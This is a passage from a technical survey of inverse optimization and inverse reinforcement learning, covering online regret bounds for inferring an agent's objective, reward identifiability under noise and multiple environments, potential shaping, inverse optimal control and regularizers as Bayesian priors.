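where d is the number of weights and T has to be larger than 2(d + ln(1/β)). With ten weights, 1,000 decisions and 95% confidence, this share is at most 2.6%. The bound shrinks as 1/T, faster than the 1/√N bound of Bertsimas and colleagues, which also covers imperfect decisions. Fatemi and colleagues prove that methods of this type can't do better in general, apart from a constant factor. The basic result has a loophole, since the agent's choice counts as optimal even if it ties with many others, as in the example with the signal. They close it by using the incenter, under conditions that make its predicted choice unique.

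### Choosing the next test

An observer who can choose the agent's next situation, such as a developer testing an AI system, can pick a useful one. If w could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.667, a test with its threshold in the middle, at 0.583, halves the range whatever the agent does. A shared limit of the form 7x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ b has this threshold, because an agent with weights in the ratio 7 to 5 is indifferent between points on the line 7x₁ + 5x₂ = b. Starting from the original range of 0.5 to 1, ten such tests would locate w to within 0.0005.

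With many weights, each comparison cuts the set along only one plane, and the observer has to choose which cut to make. Gupta and Zhang develop a method for this, called adaptive sampling, which picks the next values of the agent's limits from those the observer is allowed to set. Finding the best values to test is a hard problem with whole-number variables and nonlinear terms, so they use a faster approximate method. In simulations of customers' preferences and of production planning, choosing tests this way significantly reduced the number needed.

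The most informative tests are also those in which an imperfect agent is most likely to mislead the observer. An agent with w = 0.65 values (1,4) in option set B at 2.05 and (3,0) at 1.95. If it accepts any option within 0.1 of the best, it may choose (3,0), and an observer who assumes that choice is optimal would rule out every w below 0.667, including the true one. As the range of possible w narrows, tests that split it evenly tend to offer the agent more options with nearly equal values. The observer can repeat each test if the mistakes are random, or rule out only objectives under which the agent's choice would have been clearly worse than the best option.

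### Learning while making recommendations

An assistant often has to act before it has finished learning. Online inverse optimization describes this as a series of rounds. In round t, the assistant sees the options and recommends one, yₜ. It then sees the agent's own choice, x̂ₜ, but never learns how good either option was. The assistant aims to keep its total regret over all rounds small. Its regret in round t is θ·(x̂ₜ − yₜ), where θ is the agent's true weights.

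Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, showed that simple updates are enough. In one version, the assistant recommends the best option under its current guess θₜ and then shifts the guess towards what the agent chose:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(x̂ₜ − yₜ),

where η is a small step size. If the guess is (0.3, 0.7), the assistant recommends (1,3) in option set A. When the agent chooses (3,1), the difference is (2, −2), and a step of 0.1 moves the guess to (0.5, 0.5). If the guess leaves the set of weights considered possible, the assistant moves it back to the nearest point in that set.

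To see why this works, consider how far the guess is from the truth. Before any such correction,

‖θ − θₜ₊₁‖² = ‖θ − θₜ‖² − 2η(θ − θₜ)·(x̂ₜ − yₜ) + η²‖x̂ₜ − yₜ‖².

The assistant's recommendation is optimal under θₜ, so θₜ·(x̂ₜ − yₜ) can't be positive. The product in the middle term is therefore at least as large as the round's regret, which means that a costly mistake pulls the guess towards the truth. Let D be the initial distance from the truth and G the largest distance between two options. Adding up T rounds gives

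total regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With the best step size, the right side equals DG√T. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles this bound on the total and halves the bound on the average. The method works for any set of options, including whole-number choices, as long as the assistant can solve the forward problem. It also works if an adversary picks the situations.

The average regret goes to zero, but the total can keep growing. Later methods reduced the total's growth to the logarithm of T. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel obtained a bound of d⁴ ln T, ignoring constant factors, and Gollapudi and colleagues improved this to d ln T. Both methods track the region where the true weights could be and guess a centre of it. The description of the region gets longer with every round. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the second method takes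 at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round, which is about 10¹⁴ for ten weights and 1,000 rounds.

Their own method also achieves d ln T, but its work per round doesn't grow with T. It stores a d-by-d matrix, rather than a region, to record the directions of past corrections. It then adjusts the guess in smaller steps along directions that have had many corrections and in larger steps along others.

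They also allow for an agent that makes mistakes. If Δ is the total value the agent has lost through poor choices, the bound gains an extra term of √(Δ d ln T), so quadrupling the agent's losses only doubles the extra term. The right step size depends on Δ, which the assistant doesn't know, so the method runs several copies with different step sizes and combines their guesses. In this case they measure regret against what the agent did, not the best it could have done, so an assistant with low regret may be copying the agent's mistakes.

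No method can avoid regret entirely. Suppose each of the d weights is 1 or −1, decided by a coin toss, and round i offers a choice that depends only on weight i. Past rounds provide no information about the next one, so the assistant is wrong half the time and its expected regret grows in proportion to d. This is the lower bound of Sakaue and colleagues. If the weight vector must have length 1, each weight is 1/√d or −1/√d, and the same argument gives a lower bound of order √d.

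### Bounds that do not grow with time

For several years nobody knew whether the total regret could stay below a limit of reasonable size however long the process ran. Gollapudi and colleagues had found a limit that didn't depend on the length of the process, but it grew faster than exponentially with the number of weights. Researchers first found better limits for special cases.

Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, assume that every alternative is worse than the agent's choice by at least a fixed multiple, Δ, of its distance from that choice. The total regret is then of order 1/Δ², so the guarantee weakens quickly when the agent faces close decisions.

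Oki and Sakaue assume that the options have an exchange structure, as when an agent has to pick exactly five items out of twenty. A selection is then optimal if no single swap would improve it. Each choice shows that some items are worth more than others, and the assistant learns at least one new comparison from every mistake. Twenty items have 190 pairs, so a simple method makes at most 190 mistakes. A more refined method has a total regret of order d ln d for d items. If the agent's choices imply that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 and item 3 beats item 1, at least one choice was not optimal, and the method starts again. With C suboptimal choices, the regret bound grows by a factor of C + 1.

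*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) extends finite bounds to whole-number problems in which the agent always has a unique best option. The regret grows with d² and depends on how widely the options range, and the number of mistakes is also finite. Whole-number options can't be arbitrarily similar, so some objective always separates the agent's choice from all the alternatives by a minimum margin.

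*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) solved the general case in August 2026. It compares the problem to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model is given one good answer to a question but no feedback on whether its own answer would also have been good. The method assigns weights to a large number of candidate objectives, at several levels of precision. For each option, it adds up the weights of the candidates under which that option is nearly optimal, and the assistant recommends the option with the highest total. If the agent then chooses an option that isn't nearly optimal under a candidate, the method drops that candidate. If the agent's choice is nearly optimal under a candidate but the recommendation isn't, the method doubles that candidate's weight.

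The total weight never grows. At each level of precision, at least one candidate is so close to the true objective that it never loses its vote, and its weight doubles whenever the assistant makes a mistake larger than that level. Since this weight can't exceed the total, the number of such mistakes is limited. Adding up the regret across levels gives a total of order d. The drawback is that the number of candidates grows roughly as T to the power d.

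*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) reached the same order of regret with about d² operations per round, plus solving the forward problem once. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the algorithm and its proof from a single prompt. The method again stores a matrix of past corrections, but changes how much each new correction counts. It only requires the agent's choice to be at least as good as the assistant's recommendation by the agent's own standard, so the agent doesn't have to optimize.

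The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) matched the lower bound of √d with a randomized method that has no practical limit on its running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved √d with an efficient, deterministic method. In Cai and colleagues' method, a correction permanently shortens later steps in its direction. Gupta and colleagues remove this effect once the guess has moved far enough from where the correction was made.

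The table compares the general results for weight vectors and options of length at most 1, leaving out constant factors.

| Result | Total regret after T rounds | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | light |
| Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel | d⁴ ln T | grows with T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d ln T | grows with T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | d ln T | light |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | exponential in d |
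| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | light |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d | no polynomial limit known |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | moderate, grows with T |

With its constant, the last bound is 13√d. For 100 weights, the agent's total loss from the assistant's recommendations is therefore at most 130 units. A single recommendation can cause a loss of at most 2 units, so this limit equals 65 of the worst possible mistakes. In November, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extended the result to agents that make mistakes. If Δ is again the agent's total loss from its own poor choices, the bound is of order √d + d^¼ × √Δ and no longer depends on T.

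### Low regret without the true objective

None of these bounds implies that the assistant has found the agent's objective. As Cai and colleagues point out, an assistant can make recommendations about as good as the agent's own choices without identifying the agent's weights.

Suppose the true w is 0.6, the assistant's guess is 0.707, and the agent faces option set A every day for years. The assistant recommends (3,1) every time and has no regret. When option set B appears, it recommends (3,0), which is worth 1.8 to the agent, while the agent's own choice of (1,4) is worth 2.2. The assistant's error in w was the same throughout, but it had no consequences until option set B appeared.

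The theorem of Gupta and colleagues makes this gap explicit. Their method starts with a guess of zero, which is within 1 unit of the true weights if those have length at most 1. After any number of rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the guess is within 1.46 units of the true weights. The strongest known guarantee for recommendations therefore comes with a weaker guarantee about the objective than the method had before it received any data. Dewasurendra's voting method and Sakaue's randomized method don't need to choose an objective, and their recommendations need not be optimal for any single set of weights, so neither can be used to find out what the agent was pursuing.

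A finite bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. They can come late if the situations that expose them come late, so a long record without mistakes doesn't prove that the assistant has finished learning. This matters most when one mistake can do serious harm. The theorems assume a limit on the loss in any single round, but if the options in some rare situation differ far more than usual, the loss in that round could exceed the total from all the others.

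The assistant learns only because, after every recommendation, it sees what the agent would have chosen. Once it starts acting in the agent's place, it may no longer see those choices. Its guess then stops changing, and the bound on total regret no longer applies.

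## Inverse reinforcement learning as inverse optimization over policies

In the problems so far, the agent's choice on one day did not affect its options for the next. In a Markov decision process, each action affects which state comes next, so the observer has to explain a whole policy. With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 policies that always take the same action in the same state. With 256 states and 5 actions, there are about 10¹⁷⁹, too many to compare with the observed policy one by one. But the observer can rewrite the choice of a policy as a linear program, and the inverse of that program is again a short list of linear conditions.

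### Policies as visit frequencies

Suppose a warehouse robot is always either at a shelf or at a charging dock. At each step it can stay or move to the other place. It starts at the shelf, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The observer sees it move to the dock and stay there.

The variables of the linear program are discounted visit frequencies. The frequency μ(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The robot's one move from the shelf counts as 1, and its stays at the dock add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The agent's expected discounted reward is the sum of μ(s,a) × r(s,a), which is linear in the frequencies.

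The frequencies have to be consistent with one another, because an agent can act in a state only if it starts or arrives there. If ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of reaching s by taking action a′ in s′, then

Σₐ μ(s,a) = ν(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) μ(s′,a′) for every state s,

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the visit frequencies of some policy. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, use the same description when states and actions vary continuously.

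With 5 states and 3 actions, the forward problem has 15 variables and 5 equations, and the corners of its feasible set are deterministic policies. If the reward is a sum of features with weights θ, the value of a policy is the sum of its discounted feature totals with the same weights. The results for linear problems therefore apply to policies too. A range of weights can be consistent with the same corner, and noisy behaviour biases the estimated weights towards indifference.

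### Values and penalties

The dual of this program has one shadow price for each state. The price V(s) is the value of the state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it acts optimally. Dual feasibility requires that no action beats this value:

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Complementary slackness turns the inequality into an equation for every action the agent takes. Let p(s,a) be the gap between the two sides. A reward then explains the policy exactly when, for some function V,

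r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − p(s,a),

where p is never negative and is zero for every action the agent takes. The penalty p(s,a) is what the agent would lose by taking action a once and then acting optimally again. Chan and colleagues trace this use of inverse optimization to work by Erkin and colleagues in 2010 on problems with finitely many states and actions. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove the same result for continuous ones, even if the agent's actions depend on its history.

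Suppose the robot's true reward is 1 for each step it stays at the dock and 0 for everything else. The dock is then worth 10 and the shelf 9. The penalties are 0.9 for staying at the shelf and 1.9 for leaving the dock. The observer knows none of these four numbers, but any two values and any two non-negative penalties give a reward that makes the robot's behaviour optimal.

With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 rewards to find and 15 free numbers, made up of 5 values and 10 penalties. Seeing the complete policy therefore gives only 10 inequalities on the rewards and no equations, so the inverse-feasible set is a 15-dimensional cone. The set is larger if the agent never visits some of the states.

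Setting all the penalties to zero makes the agent indifferent between all policies. Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the penalties to add up to 1 over all states and actions. This rules out constant rewards but leaves the values V free. They also let the optimality conditions fail by up to ε, and show that the agent's policy then falls short of the optimum by at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) times ε. This factor is 11 when γ is 0.9 and 101 when γ is 0.99, so a small ε guarantees little about an agent that plans far ahead.

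### Potential shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers already knew the freedom in V as potential shaping. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state, doesn't change which policies are optimal. Designers use this to give hints, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. The added terms cancel along any run except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

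Adding a shaping term to r replaces V with V − Φ in the equation above and leaves the penalties alone. So choosing V freely is the same as shaping the reward freely. With Φ = V, shaping removes the values altogether, and only the penalties remain:

| Action | Reward for charging | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the shelf | 0 | −0.9 |
| Move to the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the dock | 1 | 0 |
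| Leave the dock | 0 | −1.9 |

A robot with the shaped reward is penalized whenever it departs from its routine, but it has no interest in charging. Both rewards make the same policy optimal as long as the warehouse stays the same.

Suppose somebody now rewires the controls at the shelf, so that "stay" carries the robot to the dock and "move" leaves it where it is. A robot with the original charging reward sends "stay" and collects a discounted reward of 9. A robot with the shaped reward keeps sending "move" and never leaves the shelf. An assistant that had inferred the shaped reward would lose its user all 9 units. The shaping term no longer cancels, because it was computed from the old transition probabilities.

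An observer could avoid this by attaching rewards to whole transitions, so that the reward also depends on the state the agent reaches. Shaping then cancels in any environment with the same discount factor. But "stay" never took the robot from the shelf to the dock before the rewiring, so its earlier behaviour gives no information about the reward for that transition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that whatever expected rewards one chooses for the actions whose dynamics changed, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. They also show that, for most kinds of data, this ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants an optimal policy for the original environment.

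### Ng and Russell's program

Ng and Russell chose one reward from the cone with a linear program. In the form that Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) give in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, the reward depends only on the state, and the agent takes one known action in each state. For each state, the margin is how much more the agent can expect from the next state if it takes the observed action than if it takes the best alternative. The program is

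maximize (sum of the margins) − c Σ |r(s)|

subject to every margin being at least zero and every |r(s)| being at most r_max.

The second term is a regularizer that favours rewards of zero in most states. Without the limit r_max, scaling up the rewards could increase the margins without bound.

For the robot, both margins equal r(dock) − r(shelf). If c is below 2, the program returns r_max for the dock and −r_max for the shelf, which correctly makes the dock the better place to be. If c is above 2, it returns zero for both. The size of the nonzero rewards therefore comes from the observer's limit. The restriction to rewards on states, rather than the robot's behaviour, ruled out the shaped reward, which gives different rewards to two actions in the same state. The same restriction ruled out the true reward, which is 1 for staying at the dock and 0 for leaving it.

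Ng and Russell's program was already convex. Zhu and colleagues rewrite it so that people without a background in optimization can enter it into a standard solver, and they show how to find the value of c at which the recovered reward becomes zero. Just below that value, the program gives the simplest nonzero reward.

They tested it on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, where every action had a 10% chance of a random move. Given the complete optimal policy, the program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score about 0. The optimal policy under the recovered reward agreed with the observed policy in 94% of the squares. The constraints make the observed action optimal in every square, so in the other 6% another action presumably ties with it.

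The program can fail when the agent pursues different goals at different times. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a simulated snake chasing a reward that jumps to a new square whenever the snake reaches it. No fixed reward explains the whole run, so the original program is likely to return zero. They split the run at each jump and fit a separate reward to each part. They supplied the jump times in their experiment, but an observer would normally have to estimate them.

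### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Most later work on IRL assumes that the agent chooses noisily. In the maximum-entropy model, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ],

where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) is the value of taking the action and V(s) = τ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ sets the amount of noise. At a very high temperature the agent acts almost at random, and near zero it almost always takes the best action. The observer looks for the weights θ that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

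In machine learning, Ziebart derived this model by choosing the most random policy among those that collect the same average amount of each feature as the demonstrator. The objective weights are the shadow prices of the matching conditions. In economics, Rust assumed that the agent always takes the best action, but that each action comes with a random bonus the observer can't see. Sanghvi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both adjust the weights until the model's policy collects as much of each feature as the demonstrator did.

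After each adjustment, the observer has to solve the agent's noisy forward problem again, which is slow when there are many states. In 1993, economists found a shortcut: estimate the action probabilities directly from the records and use them to approximate the values. Each adjustment then takes only a matrix multiplication. The shortcut is less accurate when the records are sparse, but repeating it with improved estimates can lead to the same answer as the full method.

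### The limit of vanishing noise

The maximum-entropy model looks very different from the losses of inverse optimization, but the two are closely related. Taking logarithms of the action probability gives

−τ ln π(a | s) = V(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′).

Suppose the observer adds this up along the recorded runs, discounting step t by γᵗ. On average, the value subtracted at one step cancels the value added at the next, and only the value at the start remains:

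τ × (average negative log-likelihood) = V(start) − (average discounted reward of the demonstrator).

Both terms on the right are measured under the candidate objective. The suboptimality loss has the same form but replaces V(start) with the best value achievable without noise. V(start) exceeds that value by at most τ ln k / (1 − γ), where k is the number of actions, because the randomness of each choice adds at most τ ln k. With 3 actions and γ = 0.9, the two losses differ by at most 11τ. As the noise vanishes, the scaled negative log-likelihood becomes the suboptimality loss. Sakaue and colleagues reach the same connection differently, by showing that the suboptimality loss is a Fenchel–Young loss, part of a family of convex functions that also contains the logistic loss used in statistics.

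The formula also shows that the likelihood problem is convex in θ at any fixed temperature. V(start) is the maximum over all policies of a reward that is linear in θ plus a bonus for randomness, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

At a positive temperature, the two losses can give different estimates. Suppose an agent with w = 0.7 chooses among the five corners of option set A at a temperature of 0.5. It picks (3,1) about 55% of the time, (3,0) 30% and (1,3) 11%. On average it falls 0.32 hours short of (3,1) on goal 1 and 0.03 hours short on goal 2, so the suboptimality loss is lowest at w = 0.5 and the agent appears to weight the two goals equally. The likelihood accounts for the shortfalls that noise would produce, so with enough records its estimate approaches 0.7, but the observer has to know the temperature and the form of the noise.

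If the agent always picks (3,1), the suboptimality loss is zero for every w from 0.5 to 1, but the likelihood has a single best w at every temperature. As the temperature falls, this w tends to 0.6, where the margin over the next-best option is largest and (1,3) and (3,0) are both worse by 0.4. So the maximum-entropy method also picks one objective from the inverse-feasible set.

### How noise reduces the ambiguity

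Rearranging the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(s,a) = τ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that every choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. In effect, −τ ln π(a | s), which the observer can measure, replaces the unknown penalty p(s,a). With 5 states and 3 actions, the policy supplies two independent probabilities per state, or 10 numbers. The 15 unknown rewards therefore have only 5 remaining degrees of freedom, one for each state's value. If the observer doesn't know the temperature τ, there are generally 6.

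Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is the same for the Boltzmann model, in which the agent calculates each action's value as if it would act optimally afterwards, then chooses noisily. They find a similar effect when people compare pieces of behaviour. If people always preferred the better piece, their answers would mostly reveal how the rewards rank. If they err more often when the pieces are close in value, the error rates also reveal how much better one piece is. With unlimited such comparisons, the observer can recover the reward of every possible transition.

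This gain depends on observing unlikely actions, which takes a lot of data. At a temperature of 0.2, a Boltzmann version of the robot would stay at the shelf on about 1% of its visits, so the observer could soon estimate that penalty. The robot would leave the dock only about once in 13,000 visits. An agent's strongest preferences are the hardest to measure because it rarely acts against them. The gain vanishes if the mistakes have some other cause. If the robot stays at the shelf because a wheel sticks, the observer will mistake a mechanical fault for a weak preference.

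Because V is still free, it can be set to zero everywhere. The reward is then just τ ln π, and the agent has no concern for the future. Any policy that gives every action some probability can be explained this way. Cao and colleagues see the fundamental difficulty of IRL as separating what an agent gets now from what it expects to get later.

### Observing the agent in several environments

One way to separate the two is to change how actions lead to later states. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies usually determine the reward up to a constant. With 5 states and 3 actions, there are 15 equations, one for each state and action, and 10 unknown values, 5 for each agent. Unless the environments are too similar, these equations leave only the constant undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability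 from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same question for two and three agents. The constant is still undetermined there, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change any policy.

| What the observer knows exactly (5 states, 3 actions) | Rewards that still fit |
|---|---|
| One deterministic optimal policy | a 15-dimensional cone |
| Boltzmann choice, unknown temperature | generally 6 dimensions |
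| Boltzmann choice, known temperature | 5 dimensions |
| Boltzmann choice in two sufficiently different environments, known temperature | 1 dimension, the constant |

These counts assume perfect measurements, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors can have large effects when the environments are nearly alike. Suppose the observer also watches a second robot with the same reward but a lower discount factor. Solving the equations gives the difference in value between the dock and the shelf as an average of two measured quantities, divided by the difference between the discount factors. Errors of 0.01 in those quantities can change the result by up to 0.025 if the second discount factor is 0.5, and by up to 1 if it is 0.89. An error of 1 is as large as the true difference in value for a robot without noise.

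A deadline can help an observer identify an agent's rewards, as a second discount factor can. At the last step the robot has no future to consider, so its choices reveal only the immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also reveal how much more it values being at the dock than at the shelf. Cao and colleagues prove that a long enough series of such steps determines the reward up to a constant, if the agent can reach every state, its actions have sufficiently varied effects and the observer knows what reward the agent receives at the end. Two steps are enough for the robot. Developers may be able to change an AI system's deadline even when they can't change its discount factor.

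An observer who can choose the environments doesn't need noise. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as the scale of the reward, from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. An observer can remove the second kind with well-chosen environments, and the number needed grows only as the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of unknown rewards and ε the desired accuracy. For observers who can use only certain environments, the paper offers a method that picks each one to shrink the set of possible rewards as much as it can. In a simple maze, this did much better than IRL from a single environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the idea to a series of tasks, with the aim of doing well on new ones. Earlier work with several environments had aimed only at copying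 good behaviour in those environments.

### The cost of estimating the whole set

An observer who can't vary the environment can report the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. If the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities, the equation with values and penalties describes this set completely. But the observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples.

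Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how many samples this takes when the agent acts for H steps in a problem with S states and A actions. To estimate the set with accuracy ε and probability 1 − δ, any method needs a number of samples of order

(H³ S A / ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S).

Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the samples needed, because there are S²A transition probabilities to learn. Sampling every action in every state equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this minimum number of samples, so cleverer sampling can't help much in the worst case.

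An observer with only a fixed set of records can't try the actions that the agent avoided. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore replaces the set of rewards that explain the behaviour with two sets. The smaller contains rewards that explain the behaviour whatever the untried actions would have led to, and the larger contains those that explain it for at least one possibility. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes these as the tightest inner and outer sets that an observer can learn from such records. These results mostly concern optimal agents, though *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the approach to agents that aren't optimal.

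### Inverse optimal control

Control engineers took up inverse problems long before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a quadratic cost from the controller that minimizes it. Suppose a device has position x and the controller adds a correction u at each step, so that the next position is x + u. The controller minimizes the sum of qx² + u² over all later steps, where qx² penalizes distance from zero and u² penalizes effort. If it always corrects half the distance, u = −0.5x, then q must be 0.5.

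Now suppose the observer sees u = −1.5x. The device overshoots, going from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25, but still settles at zero. This controller is not optimal for any positive q, because a correction of −0.5x would leave the device equally far from zero with a third of the effort. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, discuss the general problem and add a term to the cost that multiplies the state by the correction. For example, the cost 4.5x² + 4xu + u² makes u = −1.5x optimal. The extra term allows more controllers to be optimal for some cost, but it also increases the number of costs that fit each controller.

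Nguyen and Dao find costs that fit a controller by solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns are matrices. Their method doesn't require solving the forward problem repeatedly, and one version works from recorded data when the observer doesn't know how the system responds to corrections. If the system has fewer controls than state variables, infinitely many costs fit the same controller, even when the observer has fixed the cost of effort.

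*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (Wang, Zhang and Ringh, 2025) also uses visit frequencies, for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. It approximates the unknown value function with polynomials, which makes the inverse problem convex. As the approximation improves and more data is recorded, the agent's policy comes arbitrarily close to optimal under the estimated cost. The estimated weights approach the true ones only if the solution is unique, which is not always the case. Wang and colleagues point out, for example, that an agent that always does nothing minimizes both a² and a⁴. They leave the conditions for uniqueness to later work. On a simulated inverted pendulum, their controllers still coped better with new conditions and model errors than controllers that copied the recorded actions. An estimated cost can therefore be useful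 in new conditions even if no one has shown that it is the true one.

### Gains from the formulation and gains from assumptions

The two traditions now overlap so much that a comparison has to look at particular methods.

| Method | Dynamics | Assumed behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell; Zhu and colleagues | known | optimal, complete policy known | one reward that fits exactly |
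| Kamoutsi and colleagues | known or sampled from a simulator | optimal | a reward under which the agent is nearly optimal |
| Wang and colleagues | known | optimal and deterministic | a cost that explains the behaviour as data accumulate |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | known in the basic version | noisy, temperature fixed | the most likely weights |
| Metelli and colleagues | sampled from a simulator | optimal | the whole set of rewards that fit |

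The convexity often credited to inverse optimization comes from two assumptions that IRL can also make. The reward must be linear in its unknown weights, and the observer must know the dynamics or estimate them separately. Under these assumptions, maximum-entropy IRL is convex too. If a neural network represents the reward, neither approach is convex in the network's parameters. The 1.65 seconds that Zhu and colleagues report also depend on their inputs, since they gave the program the full transition matrix and the optimal action in all 256 squares. Someone who had to estimate these from a few recorded runs would spend most of their effort on the estimation.

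The drop from 15 dimensions to 5 comes entirely from the noise model. Inverse optimization with the same noise model would also give 5 dimensions, and either method would give the cone if the agent is assumed to be exactly optimal. Adding a second environment helps with both methods, and it is the only one of these gains that comes from new evidence about the agent.

The linear-programming formulation treats the agent's values as unknowns alongside the reward, so the observer solves one problem for both and doesn't have to work out the optimal policy for each candidate reward. The economists' shortcut also avoids most of that work, but it needs estimates of how often the agent takes each action, while the linear program can use records of an optimal agent that never takes most actions. The values and penalties are also a certificate that anyone can use to confirm that the reward explains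 the policy. If no non-trivial reward fits, the conditions have no solution, whereas a maximum-likelihood fit returns weights either way, so the observer has to test separately whether the model describes the agent.

In practice, methods from the IRL tradition scale better than those from inverse optimization. Kamoutsi and colleagues acknowledge that the leading algorithms for continuous problems work well in experiments, although they lack formal guarantees. Most of these algorithms match the demonstrator's policy instead of solving for the reward, so what they recover depends heavily on the environment they were trained in. The method of Kamoutsi and colleagues has guarantees, but the observer must choose the features and the building blocks of the value function in advance, and the error bound grows as these approximate the truth less closely. An engineer may be able to list suitable features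 for a robot arm. Nobody has a comparable list for a system that acts by writing text, so the observer would have to guess, and a poor guess would weaken the guarantee.

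## Regularization as a prior over values

Behaviour usually fits many objectives, so most methods add a regularizer, a term that favours some objectives over others regardless of the data. Ahuja and Orlin's distance from a prior guess is one example, and the penalty on nonzero rewards in Ng and Russell's program is another. Chan and colleagues write the general problem as

minimize κh(θ) + (average loss over the observed decisions),

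where h is the regularizer and κ sets its strength. When h is the distance from a fixed set of weights, they interpret those weights as a belief the observer held in advance. Under certain conditions, Bayes' rule makes this interpretation exact.

### Penalties and the priors they match

Suppose the observer gives every objective a prior probability P(θ) before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood P(data | θ) is the probability of the observed behaviour if θ is the agent's objective. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ after seeing the behaviour, called the posterior, is proportional to P(data | θ) × P(θ). The most probable objective is therefore the one that minimizes

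−ln P(data | θ) − ln P(θ).

If the loss equals the negative log-likelihood of the observed behaviour and the penalty equals the negative log-prior, apart from constants that do not depend on θ, then minimizing their sum gives the most probable objective given that behaviour. Common penalties correspond to familiar priors.

| Penalty | Matching prior |
|---|---|
| κ(θ − θ⁰)² | Gaussian, centred on θ⁰ with variance 1/(2κ) |
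| κ\|θ − θ⁰\| | Laplace, with a sharp peak at θ⁰ and an average deviation of 1/κ |
| zero inside a set, infinite outside it | uniform inside the set, zero elsewhere |

A hard restriction, such as a rule that no weight may be negative, is the most extreme of these priors because it gives the excluded values zero probability, which no amount of data can raise.

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of separate decisions, so their losses add up, whereas the general problem above uses the average loss. An observer who keeps κ fixed therefore gives the prior as much influence after a million decisions as after one. To match a fixed prior, κ must be proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of decisions.

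### Pulling an estimate towards 0.8

When the agent chose (2, 1.5) from option set A, the suboptimality loss was lowest at w = 0.5, which would make the agent indifferent between its goals. Suppose the observer has a prior guess of w = 0.8 and adds the penalty κ(w − 0.8)². Between 0.5 and 0.8, raising w increases the loss at a rate of 1.5 and reduces the penalty at a rate of 2κ(0.8 − w). The two rates are equal at w = 0.8 − 0.75/κ, as long as this is at least 0.5.

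| κ | Estimate of w | Standard deviation of the matching prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.22 |

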